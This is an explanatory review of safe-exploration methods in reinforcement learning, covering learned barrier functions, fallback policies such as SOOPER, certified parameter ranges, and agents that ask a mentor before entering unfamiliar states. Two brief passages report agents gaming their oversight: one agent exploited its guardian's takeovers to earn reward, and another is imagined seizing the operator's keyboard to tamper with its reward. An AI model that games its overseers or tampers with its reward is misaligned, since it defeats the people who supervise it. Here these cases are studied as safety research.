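Engineers often keep robots safe with a barrier function, h, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. In a simple version, each step from a state s to the next state s′ must satisfy

h(s′) − h(s) ≥ −αh(s).

With α = 0.2, a robot at h = 1 may drop to 0.8 in one step, while a robot at 0.1 may drop only to 0.08. The robot therefore has to approach the boundary more and more slowly. If it is already on the unsafe side, at h = −0.5, its next state must have an h of at least −0.4. A function like h is hard to design by hand for a complex robot.

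Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, learn a barrier function, h, from recordings of the demonstrator's states, without its actions or any safety labels. They start from adversarial imitation, in which a classifier learns to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's while the learner is trained to make the two indistinguishable. They require the classifier to have the form of a barrier function. Training makes h positive in the demonstrator's states and negative in the learner's, and the learner is trained to stay where h is high.

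In a simulated maze with a wall that was absent during training, robots trained by a standard imitation method, GAIL, collided in 20.5% of attempts, and those trained by a planning method, MPAIL, collided in 12.3%. Adding the barrier reduced both collision rates to zero, but it also reduced MPAIL's average reward from 0.455 to 0.338.

The researchers then tested the methods on a small wheeled robot, with 20 attempts each across four arrangements of obstacles.

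| Method | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| MPAIL | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| GAIL with barrier | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| MPAIL with barrier | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

GAIL with the barrier avoided every collision but almost never reached its destination. The planning version did much better and had no collisions in 20 attempts, though that result is still consistent with a true collision rate of up to 14%. The robots trained in a simulator with randomly placed obstacles and kept colliding as they learned. A barrier function guarantees safety only if it satisfies the barrier condition everywhere, but training merely encourages this in the states it samples.

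The method labels all the learner's states as unsafe and all the demonstrator's as safe, so it again mislabels harmless states that no demonstrator visited. Vishwakarma and colleagues acknowledge that the barrier can become too cautious when the demonstrations cover only a few of the valid ways to do a task.

### Adding examples of bad behaviour

A recording labelled as bad can clarify some cases that good recordings leave open. If someone crosses the centre cell of the small grid and a supervisor marks the walk as unacceptable, the designer no longer has to guess why everyone else went around. According to Vishwakarma and colleagues, SafeDICE (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) learns offline from recordings that include labelled examples of undesirable behaviour, and adjusts how often the policy visits each state and action to avoid violations. It does not have to learn a reward first.

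SafeDICE trains offline, so its training causes no new accidents, but it cannot adapt once the agent starts to act. It also needs examples of bad behavior. A company may have these in its accident records, and a simulator can produce them harmlessly, but a designer should not have to cause a real crash to get them. Even when examples are available, a label on a whole recording does not show which step was the mistake.

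### Knowledge from earlier tasks

An agent that has already learned several tasks in the same environment can also use them to learn what to avoid. Bumping into a wall, for example, is bad wherever the agent is going. In *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues (2019) look for actions that were bad in all the known tasks and steer exploration away from them in a new one.

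For each known task, the program measures how far an action's Q-value falls below that of the best action, as a share of the best value. It then multiplies the action's average shortfall by a measure of how evenly the shortfall is spread over the tasks. Suppose there are two known tasks. Moving into a wall has a Q-value of 3 in the first, where the best action has 6, and 4 in the second, where the best has 8, so its shortfall is 0.5 in both. Turning left also has a shortfall of 0.5 in the first task, but it is the best action in the second, so its shortfall there is 0. The final scores are 0.5 for moving into the wall and 0.24 for turning left. With the threshold of 0.35 that the researchers used in a grid world, only moving into the wall counts as undesirable.

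The program then trains a separate set of Q-values, the prior, with penalties based on these undesirable actions. When the agent is about to explore with an action whose prior Q-value is below average, the program replaces it 95% of the time with a random choice among the higher-valued actions. The agent keeps its original choice the other 5% of the time, so it can still try every action, including those that really are dangerous.

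In the grid world, most of the actions the program picked out led into obstacles, and the prior reduced the agent's collisions on a new task. In a second environment, the agent also stepped into water less often. The prior helped again in a third environment, which had continuous movement and 12 hazards. A method given the actual constraint was much safer there but learned the task poorly.

Karimpanal and colleagues calculate how the benefit depends on the prior's accuracy. Compared with random exploration, the chance of an unsafe exploratory action is multiplied by

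1 − ρ(|A|C − U) / (|A| − U),

where |A| is the number of actions, U is the number of unsafe ones, C is the probability that the prior recognises an unsafe action and ρ is how often the program uses the prior. With four actions, one of them unsafe, and ρ = 0.95, a prior with C = 0.9 cuts the risk to 18% of its original level. At C = 0.25 it makes no difference, and below that it does harm. If the prior blocks a safe action by mistake and leaves the unsafe one, the agent chooses among three actions instead of four, and the chance of picking the unsafe one rises from 25% to about 33%.

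The prior could become outdated if somebody rearranges the obstacles. Karimpanal and colleagues made four altered versions of the grid and tested how useful the old prior was as a starting point for learning a new one. It helped when they added or removed some obstacles. When they shifted most of the obstacles two cells up and to the right, it was slightly worse than starting from scratch. They measured the error in the new prior, not the number of collisions, so the test does not show how dangerous the outdated prior would have been.

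A prior can also mislead the agent when nothing in the environment has changed. If none of the earlier destinations were down a certain corridor, entering it wasted time in every earlier task, so the prior will discourage it even if the new destination is at the far end. Conversely, the prior may fail to discourage a hazard that the earlier tasks gave the agent no reason to learn about. Using more varied earlier tasks should reduce both errors, but unless the agent learns those tasks in a simulator or under supervision, it will have its first collisions while learning them.

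## A race car that learns on the track with a cautious policy to fall back on

Designers often know what an agent must not do, so they don't have to infer the constraint from demonstrations. They may also have a policy that already obeys the constraint but does the task slowly. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) use such a policy both as a fallback and as a starting point for learning. They tested their method, SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL), on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres.

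The setting is a constrained Markov decision process in which every episode's expected total cost must stay within a budget d, even before the agent has learned much. The fallback policy can come from a simulator or from recordings of the real machine.

### When the fallback takes over

At each step, SOOPER estimates what the rest of the episode would cost if the car took the learner's proposed action once and then followed the fallback policy. The estimate is pessimistic, meaning that it allows for the worst outcome that the data so far do not rule out. The learner acts if

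C + γᵗQ(s, a) < d,

where C is the discounted cost that the car has incurred in the t steps so far, Q(s, a) is the pessimistic estimate and γ is the discount factor. Otherwise the fallback acts.

Suppose that d = 10 and the car has incurred a cost of C = 6. If the discounted estimate for the learner's action is 3, the total is 9 and the learner acts. The action incurs no cost, so C is still 6 at the next step. The learner then proposes a riskier action with an estimate of 5. The total would be 11, which is above d, so the fallback takes over.

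Switching to the fallback at this point should keep the car within the budget because of the check one step earlier. The estimate of 3 already included the cost of following the fallback after the first action, and the estimate of 5 is for an action that the car never takes. The learner therefore acts only when the program estimates that the fallback could finish the episode within the budget. The proof of safety also assumes that the fallback keeps control until the episode ends.

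PI-SRL used its controller in every unfamiliar state, whereas SOOPER lets the learner enter an unfamiliar state if the remaining budget covers the pessimistic estimate. A car that has already hit a tyre therefore has less freedom to explore than one that has not.

### A charge for uncertainty

The cost estimate comes from a learned model of the dynamics. For each state and action, the model predicts the next state and measures how uncertain the prediction is. In the experiments, this measure is the disagreement among several neural networks trained on the same task. Ideally, the program would calculate the fallback's cost under the worst dynamics that are consistent with the data, but this is computationally intractable. SOOPER uses the model's average prediction instead and adds a charge to the cost of each step:

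c(s, a) + λ‖σ(s, a)‖,

where c is the ordinary cost, ‖σ‖ is the size of the uncertainty and λ is a weight. Wendl and colleagues prove that if λ is large enough, the resulting estimate is at least as high as the worst case.

The estimates of 3 and 5 in the example could both come from a predicted cost of 2. With λ = 10, a total uncertainty of 0.1 over the rest of the episode adds 1 to the estimate, and 0.3 adds 3. SOOPER would then be rejecting the second action only because the model has too little data about where it leads. If later episodes reduce that uncertainty to 0.1, SOOPER will accept the action.

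The proof needs a much larger weight. For a system with four state variables, a maximum cost of 1 per step, γ = 0.99, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and model error bounds of twice the estimated uncertainty, the formula gives

λ = 99 × 3 × 2 / 0.1 = 5,940.

A total uncertainty of 0.002 would then use up a budget of 10 by itself. A designer would presumably choose a smaller weight by experiment, but then the proof would no longer apply. In a simulated task of swinging up a pole on a cart, the agent stayed within its limit more reliably with larger weights and earned more reward with smaller ones.

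### Imagined drives that end early

The learner trains mostly on drives simulated with the learned model, where a crash does no damage. Each simulated drive ends when the switching rule would switch to the fallback policy. The learner then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of the reward the fallback policy would collect from there.

Suppose driving through a narrow gap between two tyres would earn 12, and a wider route would earn 9. On the way to the gap, the rule would call the fallback after the learner had earned 3, and the fallback could be relied on to earn another 4. Ignoring discounting, the attempt is worth 7, so the learner prefers the wider route. If the imagined drive continued through the gap, the learner would expect to earn 12 and keep proposing this route, and the fallback would keep interrupting it on the real track.

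Wendl and colleagues tested a version without the early endings on the cart-pole task and a simulated race car. Its costs stayed high, while the normal version's costs fell and it used the fallback less often as training went on.

The early endings also let the learner maximise an ordinary reward with a standard algorithm, without handling a separate constraint. EGPO's driving agent exploited its guardian's takeovers to earn reward. SOOPER's learner can also benefit from a handover, but it should learn to choose one only if it finds no better plan of its own.

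### Why the agent also seeks uncertainty

Pessimism alone could prevent the agent from improving. At first, the program can show that a policy is safe only if that policy stays within the budget under every version of the dynamics that fits the data. The best policy may fail this test just because nobody has driven that way yet, and an agent that pursues only predicted reward may never collect the missing data.

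SOOPER therefore adds a bonus for uncertainty to the learner's reward in the imagined drives. Uncertainty now raises an action's reward but makes the action less likely to pass the safety check. As a result, the car explores unfamiliar states as far as its budget allows. The data it collects there reduce the model's uncertainty. This lowers the uncertainty penalty in the cost estimate, so the program can show that more policies are safe.

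Earlier methods usually did this in two stages. ActSafe first explores without regard to reward, then looks for a good policy, so it may perform very badly in the first stage. SOOPER combines the two stages, but a designer still has to choose the size of the bonus. In the cart-pole task, a small bonus left the agent with too few safe options, and a large one made it spend too long exploring.

### The two guarantees and their assumptions

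The first theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode. The second concerns cumulative regret, which adds up how far each episode's expected reward falls short of that of the best permitted policy. After N episodes, the regret is at most proportional to

Γ^(7/2) × √N,

where Γ is the most information that this amount of data could provide about the dynamics.

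Sublinear growth means that the average shortfall per episode approaches zero. If the regret were 10√N, for example, it would be 100 after 100 episodes and 1,000 after 10,000, so the average would fall from 1 to 0.1. But Γ also grows with N, so the bound is sublinear only if Γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of N. Γ grows that slowly for some very smooth kinds of dynamics, but not for all kinds.

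The theorems rest on the following assumptions:

- Random disturbances are independent and Gaussian, with the same variance at every step. (The researchers note that some similar distributions would also work.)
- The dynamics, reward and cost change gradually with the state and action, at rates whose limits the designers know.
- The dynamics belong to a known class of functions with a known limit on their complexity, so that data from one state are informative about others.
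- The true dynamics stay within the model's uncertainty bounds throughout learning.
- The best permitted policy has an expected cost strictly below the budget, though the margin can be tiny.
- The fallback policy keeps within the budget under every version of the dynamics that the designers' initial knowledge allows.

The last assumption matters most, because SOOPER can only be as safe as its fallback. If the fallback's true expected cost is 12 and the budget is 10, an episode in which it drives from the start breaks the constraint. To rule this out, designers need a reliable upper bound on how much their simulator differs from the real machine. The paper also appears to require that, from every state, the fallback's expected future cost be no higher than the best permitted policy's. The fallback would then have to recover well even from positions it would never reach on its own.

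The race car doesn't satisfy all of these assumptions. Its cost jumps from zero to a positive value at the edge of an obstacle instead of changing gradually. Neural networks can also make the same wrong prediction, and the true dynamics may then lie outside the model's bounds. The experiments therefore show how well a practical version works but don't confirm that the theorems apply to it.

### Tests in simulation

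Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with three other methods, all starting from the same policy. CRPO increases reward while the estimated cost is within the limit and otherwise reduces the cost. The primal-dual method subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward and raises the multiple when the cost is too high. Both work mainly by correcting violations after they occur, and neither guarantees safety during learning.

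SAILR, a 2021 method by Wagener, Boots and Cheng, is closer to SOOPER. It calls a backup policy when the learner's action looks too dangerous compared with the backup's, and it also treats each call as the end of an episode. In SAILR the designer chooses the reward for that ending, whereas SOOPER calculates it from the fallback's expected performance. SAILR's reward guarantee covers how well the policy eventually performs, but not how much reward it collects while learning. The guarantee also depends on calls to the backup becoming rare, and according to Wendl and colleagues, no formal conditions ensure that they do.

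The first comparison used five simulated tasks, including walking, balancing a pole and driving. The researchers trained each fallback policy on one version of the dynamics, then let the agent learn on another. In the walking and cart-pole tasks, they varied properties such as friction, motor strength and pole length. For the race car, they trained the fallback on a model that left out how the tyres interact with the ground, then let the agent learn on one that included it.

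SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout learning on all five tasks. On each task, it earned at least about as much reward as any other method that also stayed within the limit. But the researchers estimated costs by averaging 128 runs, so a single bad run could be hard to see. If one run had a cost of 200 and the other 127 had none, the average would be about 1.6.

SOOPER also worked with camera images. In the cart-pole task, the agent received three successive 64 × 64-pixel greyscale images. An image network trained on the altered dynamics reduced them to a short list of numbers, and SOOPER learned a model of how those numbers changed. SOOPER stayed within the limit and came close to the best possible reward.

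In another test, the researchers trained the cautious fallback policy entirely on recorded data. The data consisted of 2 million transitions (single steps from one state to the next) from a navigation task in which an agent must reach goals while avoiding vases and hazardous areas. Starting from this policy, SOOPER stayed within the limit and outperformed all three alternatives.

The fallback policy also helped the agent learn. In one experiment, the researchers halved the radius of the goal from 0.3 to 0.15, which made it harder to find. Agents that started from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes. Another agent started from the policy for the larger goal but used braking as its fallback, which prevents collisions but does not bring the agent closer to the goal. It stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER.

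SOOPER was also fairly robust to poor starting conditions. It reached the best performance without breaking the limit when it started from each of three fallback policies with different levels of caution. It stayed safe when the researchers added random noise of up to 0.25 to actions on a scale from −1 to 1, although this noise violates the assumption about disturbances. The fallback policies had not been trained with the noise, but they were cautious enough to cope with it.

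### On the real track

The real car was harder to control. The computer chose an action 60 times a second, and the car's response and the measurements of its position were both delayed. The fallback policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics. SOOPER then improved on that policy using data from the track. The researchers repeated the experiment with five random seeds, which set the random choices in training.

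By the end, the car earned roughly twice the fallback policy's reward, and its reported costs stayed within the limit throughout. Wendl and colleagues report only the mean and standard error over the five repetitions, so an occasional run could still have exceeded the limit.

The cost was the car's kinetic energy at each step it spent inside an obstacle's boundary, plus 1 for each step outside the arena. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so hitting a tyre at 2 metres per second adds four times as much cost per step as hitting it at 1 metre per second. This makes sense for a small car among tyres, where a gentle touch does little harm. The car can therefore touch obstacles and still satisfy the constraint.

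The researchers repeated the experiment with a fallback trained on 25,000 recorded transitions, or roughly ten minutes of driving. The car again improved while staying within the limit. But the recordings came from the simulator-trained policy driving the real car, so learning a fallback from recordings still requires someone or something to drive acceptably first.

### What a limit on expected cost allows

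As in any constrained Markov decision process, a limit on expected total cost does not forbid any particular state. The switching rule cannot undo an unlucky crash, because once the crash has added to C, it is too late to call the fallback.

Discounting weakens the guarantee further for accidents late in a long episode. With γ = 0.99, a cost at step 300 is multiplied by 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A crash that costs 100 would add about 5 to the discounted total, so a policy that always crashed at that step could stay within a budget of 10. The researchers reported undiscounted costs in their experiments, so this problem affects the theorem but not the measurements. A designer can raise the cost of a crash or lower the budget, but there may be no fallback policy that meets a very small budget.

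SOOPER also learns in separate episodes, and the car returns to a starting position before each one. This is easy with a small car on an indoor track, but a delivery vehicle or a power station cannot simply start again after a bad episode. Wendl and colleagues name limits on particular states and learning without resets as open problems.

### Learning to be safe before the task is known

SOOPER's fallback already does the designer's task or a similar one. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* instead trains a policy, called the safe guide, before the task is known. Training takes place in a simulator or laboratory where accidents are acceptable, and the agent receives costs but no task reward. The guide learns to move around as widely as it can without exceeding the cost limit.

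Once the task is known, a second policy, the student, begins to learn it in the real environment. The guide collects the first data, and the student imitates the guide while the student is unreliable. The guide's influence then fades. In the experiments, this allowed safe transfer and helped the student solve the task faster.

The paper proves that a guide that is safe in training is also safe in the real environment if the available actions are the same, the real cost limit is no stricter, and the details left out of the training environment don't affect future costs. For example, a guide can use its own position and a threat's position to avoid the threat, without information about where the goal is.

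One guide can therefore serve many tasks, whereas SOOPER's fallback is most useful when it already earns some reward. But the third condition is hard to meet, because the training environment must reproduce the dynamics that affect safety. SOOPER's analysis allows the simulator to differ from reality if the designers can bound the difference. The proof for the guide also applies only to the guide acting alone, not to the student that gradually replaces it.

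### Testing a plan against many models

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which shares four of SOOPER's six authors, proposes an alternative to SOOPER's penalties and bonuses. Vignola, Lee and colleagues argue that penalties for uncertainty can make an agent too cautious and that exploration bonuses need careful tuning. Their method samples several possible models of the dynamics and accepts a policy only if its predicted cost is low enough in all of them. Suppose the limit is 10 and three models predict costs of 5, 7 and 12. The method rejects the policy because the third prediction is over the limit, even though the average is 8.

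The method also replaces the exploration bonus with a minimum amount of uncertainty that each policy must encounter. If the policy with the highest predicted reward already meets this minimum, the agent does no extra exploring. When no safe policy can meet it, the program has little left to learn, so it stops.

Vignola and colleagues prove that their method is safe during learning if one of the sampled models is close to the truth. To be 95% confident of this, they would need about 66,000 models for a system with 4 state variables and about 32 trillion for one with 12, using illustrative values for the other quantities in their formula. They say far fewer are enough in practice. On a real race car, with three random seeds, their method improved on its starting policy and kept the cost within the limit. A version that used only the average cost estimate incurred higher costs.

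Their optimality theorem is also limited to policies that the agent could reach from a safe starting policy through gradual changes that keep every intermediate policy safe. A car that starts with a safe route to the left of an obstacle may never find a faster route to the right, because the routes in between go through the obstacle.

### Blending and removing the fallback

SOOPER switches completely from one policy to the other. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that abrupt switching can make learning harder. If the fallback replaces two dangerous actions with the same safe one, the outcomes are identical, so the learner gets no information about which proposed action was worse. SOOPER's early endings partly address this problem by showing the learner which plans lead to an interruption.

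Cao and colleagues blend the two actions instead:

action = (1 − w) × learner's action + w × safe action,

where the weight w rises from 0 to 1 with the estimated risk. If the learner wants to steer 20 degrees to the right, the safe policy would go straight and w = 0.5, the car steers 10 degrees. The random variation in the learner's actions also halves, so the agent explores less as the danger increases. The researchers tested this on a real cart-pole as well as in simulation.

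However, an action halfway between two safe actions is not always safe. If the two policies would pass an obstacle on opposite sides, the blended action may lead straight into it. The method's mathematics ensures only that the machine can carry out the blended action. Switching completely from one policy to the other avoids this particular problem.

Some designers would like to remove the fallback after training. In *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique*, Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues (2026) start with an existing policy in control most of the time and gradually hand over to the learner, which acts alone by the end. Their method reached the goal more often throughout training than the others they tested, but they state that it does not guarantee that the agent will satisfy safety constraints. SOOPER's theorem does not justify removing the fallback either, because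 it applies to the learner and the fallback together.

### Certifying the updated policy itself

An agent would not need a fallback if every policy it could learn were safe. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) calculates a range for each parameter of a safe neural network, such that the network stays safe with any combination of values within these ranges. The agent then learns a new task with an ordinary algorithm. If an update moves a parameter outside its range, the program moves it back to the nearest permitted value. For example, if a parameter may vary between 0.48 and 0.52 and an update raises it to 0.55, the program sets it to 0.52.

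The designers must specify which actions are unsafe in each state. The program then requires the network to give the safe actions a large enough total probability. If a state has three safe actions and one unsafe one, the safe actions must together have more than 75%. At least one of them then has more than 25% and the unsafe action has less, so an agent that always takes its most probable action will choose a safe one.

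Anisimov and colleagues tested this on a small grid representing a frozen lake with holes. The agent learned one arrangement of holes and then another, and the researchers checked whether it could still cross the first lake safely. The table shows averages over ten repetitions. Elastic weight consolidation, a standard method, penalises changes to important parameters but does not forbid them.

| Method | Safe runs on the first lake | Success on the second lake |
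|---|---|---|
| Ordinary further training | 10% | 100% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% |

Unlike the penalty, the hard limit preserved safety, and in this test it did not reduce performance on the new task. On the largest lake, with 8 × 8 cells, SafeAdapt performed slightly worse on the new task. The proof covers only safety, so the ranges may also exclude every policy that does the new task well.

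The method needs a finite list of states and actions, so it could not yet control a race car. It also guarantees safety only on the original task, so it does not prevent the agent from falling through the new holes while learning to cross the second lake.

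## An agent that asks a mentor before entering unfamiliar situations

In the theory of safe exploration, a mentor is a trusted person or policy that the agent can ask to act in its place while it learns. For example, someone who knows a frozen lake could help an agent avoid the holes by taking over where the agent is unsure. SOOPER's fallback acts when the estimated cost is too high, whereas a mentor acts mainly when the agent knows too little, and the agent learns from what the mentor does. The aim is for the agent to ask less and less often but still do about as well as the mentor, without a simulator or a fresh start after each mistake.

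### Why trial and error is not enough

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes an environment with two states and two actions. As long as the agent takes action A, it stays in the first state and earns 1 point per step. If it ever takes action B, it moves to the second state and earns nothing from then on. The second state is a trap, because no later action can make up for entering it. Another environment is identical except that A and B are swapped.

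An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in must still pick an action. If it picks A with probability p, it falls into the trap with probability 1 − p in one environment and p in the other, so the probability is at least 50% in at least one of them. There, the agent loses about 500 points on average over 1,000 steps and 5,000 over 10,000. A better learning algorithm cannot help, because the agent has no evidence before its first choice.

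Most theoretical guarantees avoid the problem of traps by assuming there are none, restarting the agent after each episode, or measuring its performance only from the state it has reached, as Kearns and Singh's guarantee for discounted rewards does. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed to meet such standards eventually enter every trap they encounter.

### Delegating to an adviser

At each step, the agent in Kosoy's method either acts or delegates to an adviser. If it delegates, it observes the adviser's action and the resulting state. Clouse's 1997 agent could also ask for help, but Kosoy knew of no earlier regret bound for this kind of agent.

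The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each combining possible dynamics with a possible policy for the adviser. It draws one at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps before drawing again. Before each action, the agent checks its remaining hypotheses and delegates to the adviser if the adviser would never take that action under at least one of them. In the two-state example, an agent about to take A would delegate because the adviser might always take B. After seeing the adviser take A, the agent can discard that hypothesis and never has to ask again.

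The adviser must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and must take the best action with at least some small probability. An adviser who takes the best action only 5% of the time is good enough if the other actions are safe. The agent can then learn to do much better than the adviser.

The bounds depend on the horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent. Total regret grows at most in proportion to the horizon to the power 3/4. With high probability, the number of delegations grows at most in proportion to the horizon to the power 1/4. If the horizon becomes 16 times longer, the bound on total regret becomes 8 times larger, so the bound on average regret per step halves. The bound on the number of delegations doubles. The analysis covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and the designer has to set the algorithm's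 parameters for a particular horizon in advance.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent whose list of world models can be infinite. A world model gives the probability of each observation and reward, which may depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent assigns each model a prior probability and updates it as evidence comes in. It then takes the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a fixed threshold β. It judges each plan by the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts, and prefers the plan for which that reward is highest.

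Suppose a delivery robot can cross a frozen river or take a longer route over a bridge. It has three candidate world models, and values range from 0 to 1.

| World model | Probability | Value of crossing the ice | Value of taking the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ice is firm | 80% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| The ice is firm but slippery, and the bridge is busy | 15% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| The ice will break | 5% | 0 | 0.6 |

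An agent that maximised average reward would cross the ice, which has an average value of 0.825, compared with 0.585 for the bridge. With β = 0.9, the pessimistic agent would also cross the ice. The first two models have a combined probability of 95%, so it ignores the third, and the worst case is 0.7 for the ice and 0.5 for the bridge. With β = 0.96, it has to include the third model, so the worst case for the ice falls to 0 and the agent prefers the bridge. An agent with β = 0.9 can therefore still take a 5% risk of destruction.

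Such an agent might never find out that the ice is firm. To decide whether to ask, it draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to its beliefs, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It asks the mentor when this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin. It also asks whenever every plan has a worst-case value of 0.

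With β = 0.96, the robot's own worst-case value is 0.5. If it draws the first world model and a mentor who would cross the ice, the mentor's value is 0.9, or 0.4 higher. With a margin drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, the robot asks with probability 0.4/2 = 20%. If it considers the mentor equally likely to cross the ice or take the bridge, the overall probability of asking is about 11%. If the mentor then crosses safely, the robot can rule out the third model. The worst case for the ice rises to 0.7, and the robot crosses by itself from then on.

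### Matching the mentor without breaking new ground

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's expected future reward eventually at least matches what the mentor would earn from the same position, while the probability of asking falls to zero. The proof requires that the agent's world models include the true world, that its models of the mentor include the mentor's actual policy, and that the rewards it receives stay above some positive minimum.

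The result puts no limit on how long the agent will take to become as good as the mentor. The comparison is also made from the agent's current situation, so an agent that had already wrecked the machine could satisfy it. The method's safety depends on a separate theorem about unprecedented events.

For any event that has never happened, the true world model has a "twin" that makes the same predictions until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event occurs, no observation can distinguish the two models, so their relative probabilities stay the same. If the twin's probability is above 1 − β, the agent's set of models must include it, because the models left out have a combined probability below 1 − β. Any plan that would cause the event immediately then has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

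The probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is therefore at most

(1 − β) / w,

where w is the twin's prior probability. With w = 0.001 and β = 0.99, the bound is 10, which guarantees nothing. With β = 0.99999, it is 1%. The designers do not have to describe the event or even think of it, but a program must be able to detect it from the agent's history within set limits on time and memory. Otherwise the twin may not be among the agent's models.

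The theorem covers good events as well as bad ones, so an extremely pessimistic agent would leave the first trial of a useful invention to its mentor. The theorem also no longer applies to an accident once the mentor has caused it. Rewards continue after the accident, which refutes the twin model, which predicted they would stop. The agent then avoids a repeat only if it expects the accident to reduce its reward.

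A pessimistic agent can outperform its mentor rather than just copy it. In one example, heads earns 1 point, tails earns half a point, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin. Cohen and Hutter prove that, for any β, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. They also expect a pessimistic agent to outperform people at many real tasks, because people often miss patterns that their own observations support with 99% confidence. This is plausible, but their argument is informal and they did no experiments.

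They argue, again informally, that pessimism could discourage an agent from tampering with its own reward. Suppose an operator types the reward at a keyboard, and the agent is unsure whether its reward is the number entered or a measure of the operator's satisfaction. Seizing the keyboard would bring high reward under the first model but low reward under the second, so a pessimistic agent that considers both would avoid it.

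### Action probabilities that add up to less than one

An agent that only has to behave like its mentor doesn't need a model of the world. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) apply pessimism to models of the mentor's policy rather than to models of the world. Earlier theory, including the bounds for behavioural cloning and DAgger, assumed a task that restarts. In this paper the task never restarts, and the imitator can ask the mentor to act at any step.

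The imitator considers every model of the demonstrator whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all more probable ones. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator.

| Demonstrator model | Model's probability | Left | Straight | Right |
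|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Second | 30% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Third | 10% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Imitator's own action | – | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |

With α = 0.05, the imitator considers all three models. Its own action probabilities add up to 0.7, so it asks the mentor 30% of the time. It never turns right by itself, because the third model assigns that action zero probability. With α = 0.2, it would drop the third model, turn right 10% of the time and ask only 20% of the time.

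If the true model is among those considered, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. The total probability of the action can be slightly higher because the demonstrator also acts when asked. For instance, if the first model is true, the imitator goes straight with probability 0.2 and asks with probability 0.3, so the total probability of going straight is 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.26, compared with the demonstrator's 0.2. Asking with probability θ can multiply the probability of an action by at most 1 + θ. If θ stays at 1%, the probability of a whole sequence of actions could grow by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 over 100 steps and about 21,000 over 1,000 steps. The imitator therefore has to ask less often as time passes to keep unlikely events unlikely.

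Cohen and colleagues prove that it does. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t, the expected value of θ₁³ + θ₂³ + … over an unlimited run is at most

|A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of actions and w is the prior probability of the demonstrator's true policy. A finite sum means that the probability of asking cannot stay above any fixed level forever, though the total number of requests may still be infinite. If θₜ were 1/√t, for example, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the imitator would make about 200 requests in the first 10,000 steps and continue asking indefinitely.

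The probability that the true policy stays among the considered models throughout is at least 1 − α/w, which is 99% when w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001. Making α ten times smaller reduces the risk of losing the true policy to at most 0.1% but multiplies the bound on requests by 1,000.

As long as the true policy stays in the set, the imitator never causes an event that the demonstrator has no chance of causing. For events that are unlikely but possible, the guarantee is very weak. With four actions, 100 steps and the values of w and α above, the bound is below 100% only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is below roughly 10^(−2,000,000). The theorem also assumes that the environment responds the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose the action.

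The method did far better than its bounds in a simulation of a travel agency. The demonstrator recommended restaurants to three fussy clients by choosing four features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star, with probabilities that suited each client. The imitator had about half a million models of the demonstrator. A client left if the recommendations gave strong evidence that they were chosen with the wrong probabilities.

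In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator made an average of 487 requests and no client left. Only about three-eighths of the steps called for a recommendation, so the imitator asked on about 4% of those steps. If all the models were initially equally likely, the theoretical bound on the sum of cubes would be about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The true demonstrator was among the models, so the simulation does not test what happens when it is missing.

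### Asking when no similar case is on record

The agent in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses distances between states, much as PI-SRL did, because probabilities over models are hard to compute. Its score at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these scores is its overall chance of survival. The agent never observes the scores, because in reality people see whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

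The agent relies on an assumption called local generalization. Let μ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe after action a in state s, and let m(s) be the mentor's action there. Then, for any other state s′,

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L‖s − s′‖,

where ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between the states and L is a constant. If L = 0.1 per metre, advice that the mentor gave half a metre away adds at most 0.05 to the risk.

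This assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in the worst case, an agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe as the task gets longer, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Their proof divides the states into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so the agent learns nothing about one section from advice in another.

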